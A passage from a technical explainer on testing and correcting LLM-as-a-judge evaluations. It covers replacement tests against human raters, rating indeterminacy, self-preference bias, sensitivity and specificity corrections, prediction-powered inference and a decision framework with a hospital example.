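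Calderon and colleagues recommend comparing judges by the average of $\rho^f$, which is 0.92 here. They interpret it as the probability that the judge's label is as good as or better than a randomly chosen rater's. Most of that 0.92 comes from ties, so it doesn't mean the judge is usually better than a person.

The useless judge from the start of this section can also pass the basic test. Suppose all three raters fail the same five answers out of 100, and each rater also fails three answers that the other two pass. A judge that always answers "pass" contradicts all three raters only five times, and it does better than each rater three times. With an allowance of 0.1, it counts as beating all three. Calderon and colleagues provide a modified version of the test for labels this unbalanced, and checks for rare failures, such as dangerous medical advice, need that version.

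One study tested six models with four prompting techniques on ten datasets. On nine datasets, at least one model passed the test for replacing human raters with at least one technique. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because trying up to 24 combinations on each dataset makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. The models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are also old by now, so newer judges may do better.

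### When raters label different outputs

The Alternative Annotator Test requires every rater to label the same outputs, and many datasets don't meet this condition. Crowdworkers may stop after a few items, an expert may have time to check only a few long documents, and some datasets don't record who gave which label. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of their 20 datasets could not support the older test.

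Their own test, which shares several authors with the older one, compares panels of labels instead of people. It works as follows when each panel has three labels:

1. The researcher draws a random sample of outputs from the dataset, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each output, the researcher draws three of its human labels, then makes a copy of this panel in which the judge's label replaces one of the three.
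3. The researcher calculates Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels ($R_h$) and for the mixed panels ($R_m$).
4. The researcher repeats this many times. The judge passes if the mixed panels stay above the limit below in at least 95% of the repetitions.

$$R_m > R_h - c\,(1 - R_h)$$

The researcher chooses $c$, and Omar and colleagues recommend 0.1, which allows the judge to increase disagreement by 10%. If the human panels have an alpha of 0.9, the mixed panels must stay above 0.89. If the human panels have an alpha of 0.4, the limit is 0.34. The judge can therefore lower agreement more on a subjective task and still pass. This may be reasonable, since human labels are also noisier on such tasks, but passes on open-ended and factual tasks are not equivalent.

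The judge that always answers "pass" now fails the test. In the example above, the three raters have an alpha of 0.59. Replacing one of the three labels on each item with "pass" lowers alpha to about 0.28, below the minimum of 0.55.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges on text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The pass rate rose to 47% when each judge used its best of five prompting techniques, although picking the best of several results favors those that were high by chance. Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task, so passing on one dataset is little reason to skip the test on another.

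About 100 items were often enough to test a judge. In simulations, the test was reliable at roughly that size, and judges that passed on a real dataset with 300 items often also passed with 100. A judge close to the passing limit will need more items. Each item needs at least three human labels, so 100 items require at least 300 labels, which are cheap to collect for short comments but expensive for medical records.

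The test needs three labels, so it can't be used on much of the medical data. Most cases in the physician-marked part of HealthBench have marks from only two physicians, and the eye-care study compared its judge with two doctors. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for a single expert, but one expert's labels can't show how much experts differ.

On some tasks, raters also disagree too much for a judge to be tested against them. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where the raters' agreement is at least 0.2, because below that level the raters may have no shared view for the judge to preserve. The physics essay markers produced almost unrelated rankings, so their agreement would probably be below 0.2. A researcher in that position needs clearer criteria or better-trained markers before a test of the judge would be informative.

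### When several verdicts are reasonable

Raters can disagree because one of them made a mistake, or because even a single careful rater would accept more than one label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call the second case rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It arises when context is missing or the instructions don't fully define a word such as "toxic". For example, whether the comment "you people never learn" is toxic depends on who "you people" are, which the rater may not know.

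Most studies make raters choose one label even when more than one is reasonable. If people and judges resolve these unclear cases differently, the forced choice can lead an evaluator to select the wrong judge. Suppose an evaluator needs a judge for a filter that removes every comment that could reasonably count as toxic. Of 100 comments, 60 have one reasonable label and 40 could reasonably be labeled either way. When human raters have to choose, they answer "not toxic" on those 40.

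| Hypothetical judge | Forced labels that match the raters' | Correct filter decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the 40 comments are unclear, but answers "toxic" when forced to choose | 60% | 100% |
| Considers the 40 comments clearly not toxic, and mislabels 10 of the others | 90% | 50% |

When raters and judges must choose a single label for each comment, the evaluator would choose the judge that makes the wrong decision half the time. The other judge's interpretation of the comments matches the raters' exactly, but the evaluator can see this only when raters and judges can select every label they consider reasonable.

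Collecting more forced labels doesn't solve the problem. If half the raters consider a comment clearly toxic and the other half consider it clearly not toxic, their labels split evenly. The labels also split evenly if every rater considers both labels reasonable and picks one at random. Only half the raters accept "toxic" in the first case and all of them do in the second, but researchers can't distinguish the two cases from forced labels, however many they collect. Guerdan and colleagues prove this in general for tasks whose instructions don't specify what raters should do when several labels fit.

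Researchers tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected on forced labels, where raters must pick a single answer, performed up to 30% worse than judges selected with the researchers' own method, which allows for several reasonable answers. On online comments from the Civil Comments dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced labels and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight, but Mistral Small ranked first under the researchers' method.

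That reversal depends on how often a rater who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers had to assume this figure because Civil Comments contains only forced labels. They varied it in a version of the analysis with five judges. At 20%, Claude's filter decisions matched the human ones 68% of the time and Mistral's 52%. At 30%, Claude's matched 55% of the time and Mistral's 84%. The example therefore shows how sensitive the choice of judge is to unclear cases, but not that Mistral was the better judge.

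An evaluator who hasn't collected the labels yet can easily fix this by letting raters mark every label they find reasonable, or by adding a "maybe" option and telling them to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" fit. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, selecting judges using one rating per item with complete instructions worked as well as using three ratings per item without complete instructions. The "maybe" option would also help with both replacement tests, which take a single label from each rater and can't detect that another label was also reasonable.

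Rating indeterminacy also limits what an evaluator can learn from testing a judge on code. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a judge's record on tested programs gives no evidence of how it decides cases where two verdicts are reasonable.

### What a judge that passes can still get wrong

Both replacement tests give every error the same weight, whichever model's answer it affects. In the example with three raters, the judge contradicted all of them on eight of 100 answers. Suppose five models had written 20 answers each, and the judge's eight errors were all failing answers from one model that it marked as passing. The judge would raise that model's pass rate by 40 points, which could move it from last place to first, and the judge would still pass the test.

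Self-preference would produce errors of this kind, so an evaluator who ranks models has to measure the judge's error rate on each model separately. This requires a larger sample. Even if 100 answers are enough for an overall verdict, 20 from each of five models are too few to measure each model's error rate precisely. Once the evaluator knows the error rates, they may be able to correct the scores instead of rejecting the judge.

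Omar and colleagues found that a judge can also pass their test without being aligned with a smaller group of raters, because the test pools all raters' labels. If patients and doctors value different things in medical advice and most of the raters are doctors, the judge can pass while disregarding what patients want. In such cases, Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge against each group separately.

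Even after a judge passes, the evaluator has to test it again whenever its behavior may have changed. Providers sometimes update the models behind their services without announcing it, which is one reason Norman and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot of March and April 2026. A new prompt, or answers from a new generation of models, can also change how a judge behaves.

None of this helps if the raters are wrong. On hard-to-supervise tasks, such as deciding whether a safety experiment supports its conclusion, three experts may all miss the same flaw. In a replacement test, their shared mistake counts as the right answer. Suppose all three raters overlook a flaw in 15 of 100 papers and a judge finds every one. The judge scores worse than each rater on those 15 papers because it disagrees with the whole group. If it scores better than each rater on three other papers, each rater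 leads it by 12 points, which exceeds an allowance of 0.1, or 10 points. The judge therefore fails against all three raters, even though a judge that made the same mistake as them could pass.

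## Correcting a judge's scores and deciding when not to use it

A judge that fails a replacement test can still be useful if the evaluator knows how often it errs. An evaluator who needs only a model's overall pass rate, not a correct verdict on every answer, can use the judge's error rates to remove much of the bias.

### Correcting a pass rate

The correction requires the judge's sensitivity (the share of good answers it passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers it fails). An evaluator estimates both by comparing the judge's verdicts with trusted human labels on a calibration sample.

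Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a model gives 50 good answers and 50 bad ones. The judge passes 45 of the good answers and 15 of the bad ones, so the observed pass rate is 0.6. The correction reverses this calculation:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.6 + 0.7 - 1}{0.9 + 0.7 - 1} = 0.5$$

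The formula comes from medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They point out that a raw pass rate can be too low as well as too high. The judge in this example overrates models with a true pass rate below 0.75 and underrates better ones. It would score two models with true rates of 0.3 and 0.9 at 0.48 and 0.84, shrinking the gap between them from 60 percentage points to 36.

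The formula corrects only the average. In the example, 15 of the 60 answers that the judge passed are bad, and the correction does not show which ones.

### Why each model needs its own correction

Now suppose the judge also grades its own answers, and self-preference lowers its specificity on them to 0.55. The true rate for these answers is also 0.5, but the judge passes 45% of the bad ones, so the observed rate is 0.675. The formula, still using a specificity of 0.7, corrects this to 0.625. The correction widens the false lead of the judge's own model over the other model from 7.5 to 12.5 points, because dividing by 0.6 also magnifies any error that the formula doesn't account for.

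The calibration sample must therefore include answers from every model in the comparison. A real judge's error rates can differ between models by even more than in this example. In Pombal and colleagues' data, GPT-5's specificity on code was 98% for programs by unrelated models and 62% for its own.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar failure unrelated to self-preference. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma 3's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

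| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |

Gemma 3 was actually ahead, but the shared correction put it far behind, with an interval that excluded the true value. Separate corrections avoided this false confidence, but their intervals were about 100 points wide. The judge, Gemma 4, underrated Gemma 3 even though they belong to the same family, so self-preference can't be the cause of the error.

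The intervals are wide because the formula's denominator, Youden's J, is small. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On Gemma 3's answers, it was only 0.09 for Mistral Large and 0.18 for Gemma 4, and dividing by such small numbers magnifies every other error.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model and treat a clear difference between models as a warning against a shared correction. But a shared correction can mislead even when J doesn't clearly differ. This happened on maths questions, where the two models were almost tied but the shared correction gave Qwen a lead of six to nine points.

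Two models can have the same J and still need different corrections. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model's answers, and 0.7 and 0.9 on another's. J is 0.6 for both. If the second model's true pass rate is 50%, the judge passes 40% of its answers, and applying the first model's correction gives an estimate of 17%. Evaluators therefore need to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

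A judge's error rates may also vary among one model's answers, for example by topic. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes an estimate that allows for different error rates in different groups of answers.

### A correction tested on programming feedback

Reusing human labels across models has worked better in at least one case. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each comment was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models, spending about 200 hours on five of those six sets. The task lies between checkable and open-ended, because many comments can be valid but an expert can say whether a particular one is wrong.

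Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid.

A judge's pass rate for a model includes both the valid comments the judge accepts and the invalid ones it fails to reject. The rate therefore depends on three unknowns: the share of the model's comments that are valid, the judge's sensitivity, and its specificity. The correction searches for the values that best reproduce all 196 pass rates, using the human labels to constrain the search. The error was 15.8 percentage points with no labels, and 1.2 points on the sixth model when five were labelled.

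Jain and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges do. Its largest error was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote on the same data. The evaluator still needs human labels to know that four is the right number.

The 1.2-point error appears to be an average over six tests, each leaving out a different model, while the 2.8-point error is the largest for any of the six models, so the comparison favours the correction. The models were also very similar, with five of the six giving valid feedback 93% to 95% of the time. Without a judge, guessing that each left-out model matches the median of the other five would have given an average error of 1.8 points.

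The method assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every model, an assumption that was badly wrong on Fiedler's biology questions. Jain and colleagues leave open whether the method works on more subjective tasks, where human raters may disagree.

### How many human labels a judge can save

A small calibration sample measures sensitivity and specificity only roughly. If the judge has marked a very large number of answers, the 95% interval around the corrected rate $\theta$ extends about this far on each side:

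$$\frac{1.96}{J}\sqrt{(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}$$

Here $q_1$ is the sensitivity, $q_0$ is the specificity, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of good and bad answers in the sample. For the judge in the first example, with 50 answers of each kind, the result is 12.7 points.

This is worse than ignoring the judge. If the 100 labelled answers are a random sample of the model's output, the evaluator can use the share that people passed as the estimate, with an interval of 9.8 points on each side. Evaluators have the most reason to use the formula when they are reusing labels from other models, but that is also when it is most likely to give a wrong result.

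Prediction-powered inference makes better use of human labels on the model's own answers. It starts with the human pass rate in the labelled sample, then uses the judge to estimate whether that sample was unusually good or bad. Suppose people pass 52% of the labelled answers, while the judge passes 62% of them and 60% of all the model's answers. The sample was probably a little better than average, so the method lowers the 52% by about one point. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is weaker, so a useless judge does little harm.

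The next table compares the three methods for the same judge and a true rate of 0.5. Each figure is the distance in points from the estimate to either end of its 95% interval.

| Labelled answers | Correction formula | Human labels only | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 200 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3.9 |

The improvement from the last method is worthwhile but limited, and Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do much better with random samples and pass-or-fail verdicts. A judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

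$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so 100 human labels and an unlimited number of judge verdicts are worth at most 160 human labels.

Their main result is that a judge can at best halve the number of human labels an evaluator needs if it agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model gives good answers. Suppose physicians accept 95% of a medical model's answers, and a judge agrees with the physicians on 90% of them. Among 1,000 answers, the judge makes 100 errors and the model makes 50. The limit applies because the judge's errors outnumber the failures it is supposed to count. This is most likely to happen when evaluating the best new models.

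The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model it judges, each label could in theory be worth up to eight labels used without the judge. In experiments with models from 2024 and earlier, Dorner and colleagues rarely found a label to be worth more than two, and those cases mainly involved a strong model judging a much weaker one.

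They also show that a high agreement rate is not enough to rank similar models from raw scores. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of each model's answers, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be right only if they differ by more than 20 points. For a two-point gap, the agreement rate would have to be above 99%. These are worst cases, in which all the judge's errors raise one model's score and lower the other's, but an evaluator without labels for both models can't rule them out.

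### Checks that need no human labels

Some checks need only computing time and can rule out a judge before anyone pays for labels. The simplest is to run the judge again on the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict. The rate was above 20% for 28% of the pairs and zero for about as many. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run result 95% of the time.

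The title of Yagubyan's paper makes judges sound less reliable than its results do. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and ran the judges at a setting that makes their output vary. The order of the answers also changed at random between runs, so position bias may explain some of the changes in the judges' verdicts. An evaluator can separate position bias from random error by first repeating the comparison in a fixed order and then swapping the answers.

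In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran newer judges ten times each at temperature zero, which should make output repeatable. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 chat requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Gemini's changes mostly cancelled out, and the same group of models topped its ranking in every run.

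Adding a judge from another model family revealed more than rerunning the same judge. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to win. Gemini confirmed 12 of these results in every run, but only eight held for every judge that tested them. A conclusion that changes with the judge isn't ready to publish, and even one that judges agree on may still be wrong, because judges share errors.

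Cue tests can detect some of those shared errors. *VoirDire* (2026) shows mathematically that judges' verdicts alone can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about something irrelevant, such as length. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) counts only verdict changes in excess of the rate seen in identical reruns, to exclude random changes.

If a judge scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict, the evaluator can also check whether the verdict follows from the scores. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) did this for four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, using five criteria that included correctness, safety and style. They fitted a statistical model that predicted each judge's overall verdicts from its five scores. The scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and up to 90% for a 32-billion-parameter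 version of DeepSeek-R1. Scores on most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so the judges may have been scoring a general impression rather than five separate qualities.

The unexplained variation may not all be noise. Judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion mattered for the kind of request. A judge that weighted correctness heavily for maths and style heavily for poetry would be following the prompt, but a model with one set of weights for all requests would fit its choices badly. High correlations between criteria can also arise because good answers are better on most of them. A judge that prefers the first answer on all five criteria and then picks the second is a clearer warning sign.

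### Screening judges for a dental coach

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) combined several such checks in a procedure for choosing a judge. They were developing a small model to coach dental hygiene students and wanted a judge that could run on the school's own computers. Five judges scored two candidate coaches, based on Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on seven measures.

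The procedure first checks for missing or unusable scores. It then compares each local judge with two commercial ones, and keeps the local judge if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. Next it tests whether judges favour their own model family, and whether the choice of coach depends on which judge is used. Finally, experts grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores.

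Two local judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, matched the commercial judges on six of the seven measures, and no judge met the study's criterion for favouring its own family. The checks also found that some of Qwen3-8B's answers had been cut off and that one commercial judge reported hallucinations that no other judge reported. Granite scored higher in 29 of the 35 combinations of judge and measure, but the evidence was too weak to meet the study's rule for declaring a winner.

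Under the rule for keeping a local judge, a judge passes if the data show no clear difference from the commercial judges, so a small or noisy sample makes passing easier. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a difference doesn't establish that the judges are equivalent.

The study also omitted the last stage. No dental expert graded the answers or checked the training examples, which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote. The study therefore shows that the procedure can find faults, but not that the judges it kept are accurate.

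Even together, these checks can't show that. A judge that always misses dangerous drug interactions could pass all of them, and a judge from another model family that also misses those interactions would agree with it.

### When to test again

Human labels also go out of date, because new models make different mistakes. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (ICLR, 2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues trained three models as judges in three ways. The judges learned to pick the correct one of two answers from weaker, mostly older models, and were then tested on answers from stronger, mostly newer ones.

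On olympiad-style maths problems, all nine judges were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training data explains part of the drop, since judges trained on the stronger models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on such answers than judges trained on the older ones. Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot. Judges were also less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in training.

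These were small, specially trained judges on checkable tasks, so the drop may be larger or smaller for a large general-purpose judge of medical advice. The results are still a good reason to collect new labels whenever you add a model to the comparison or change the questions.

Changing the judge requires no new human labels, because an evaluator can run the new judge on the answers that people have already labelled. Rerunning the current judge on those answers at regular intervals can also reveal unannounced updates. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* recommends recording the judge's version and the date of each test, partly because of such updates.

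### Deciding whether to use a judge

The decision is easier if the evaluator settles four matters in order:

1. **The claim.** Claiming that one model is better than another requires a correct comparison, while claiming that 95% of a model's answers are safe requires an accurate rate. A filter that blocks unsafe answers needs correct individual verdicts, which no correction of an average can provide.
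2. **The difference that matters.** The evaluator should decide how large a difference would change the decision before seeing any scores. If affordable labels can't produce an interval narrow enough to detect it, the judge can't support the claim.
3. **The measured errors.** The evaluator needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each model's answers to the kind of question at issue, with intervals. If experts disagree about the labels, a correction reproduces the standard of whoever supplied them.
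4. **The cost of a wrong verdict.** Suppose 50 of 1,000 medical answers are dangerous, and a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If physicians read only the answers that the judge fails, they read 130 instead of 1,000 and find 35 of the dangerous ones. Missing the other 15 might be tolerable in a test of a prototype, but not in a service that patients use.

These lead to one of four outcomes.

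| Outcome | When it fits | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The judge's errors are small on every model, and the difference is much larger than they could produce | Report the error rates and test again when something changes |
| Use with correction | The claim is about an average or a comparison, and the corrected interval is narrow enough | Label a random sample of each model's answers |
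| Use only to flag cases | The judge finds failures faster than random checks, but its individual verdicts aren't reliable | Decide the flagged cases and check a random sample of the rest |
| Do not use | The corrected interval is too wide, there are no trusted labels, or a missed failure would cost too much | Grade the answers themselves or make a weaker claim |

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two medical models and has decided that a 3-point lead would justify model A's higher price. A judge passes 78% of model A's answers and 74% of model B's, on 2,000 answers each. The 95% interval for this 4-point lead is about 1.4 to 6.6 points, so A looks clearly better. Physicians then label 200 random answers from each model.

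| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that physicians accepted | 140 | 148 |
| Of these, the judge passed | 129 (92%) | 136 (92%) |
| Answers that physicians rejected | 60 | 52 |
| Of these, the judge failed | 33 (55%) | 40 (77%) |

The judge recognises good answers equally well from both models but misses more of A's bad answers. A single correction based on all 400 labels would increase A's lead to seven points. Correcting each model separately gives true rates of 70% for A and 74% for B, which puts A four points behind.

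With prediction-powered inference, the 95% interval for the difference extends about seven points on each side, so A could be anywhere from 11 points worse than B to three points better. The hospital shouldn't use the judge to claim that A is better, and it doesn't have enough evidence to claim that B is better either. Narrowing the interval to four points on each side would take roughly 750 labelled answers per model, or about 50 hours of physicians' time at two minutes per answer.

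The hospital could still use the judge to choose which answers physicians read first. Physicians would also have to check answers the judge passed, because it passed 27 of the 60 model A answers that physicians rejected.
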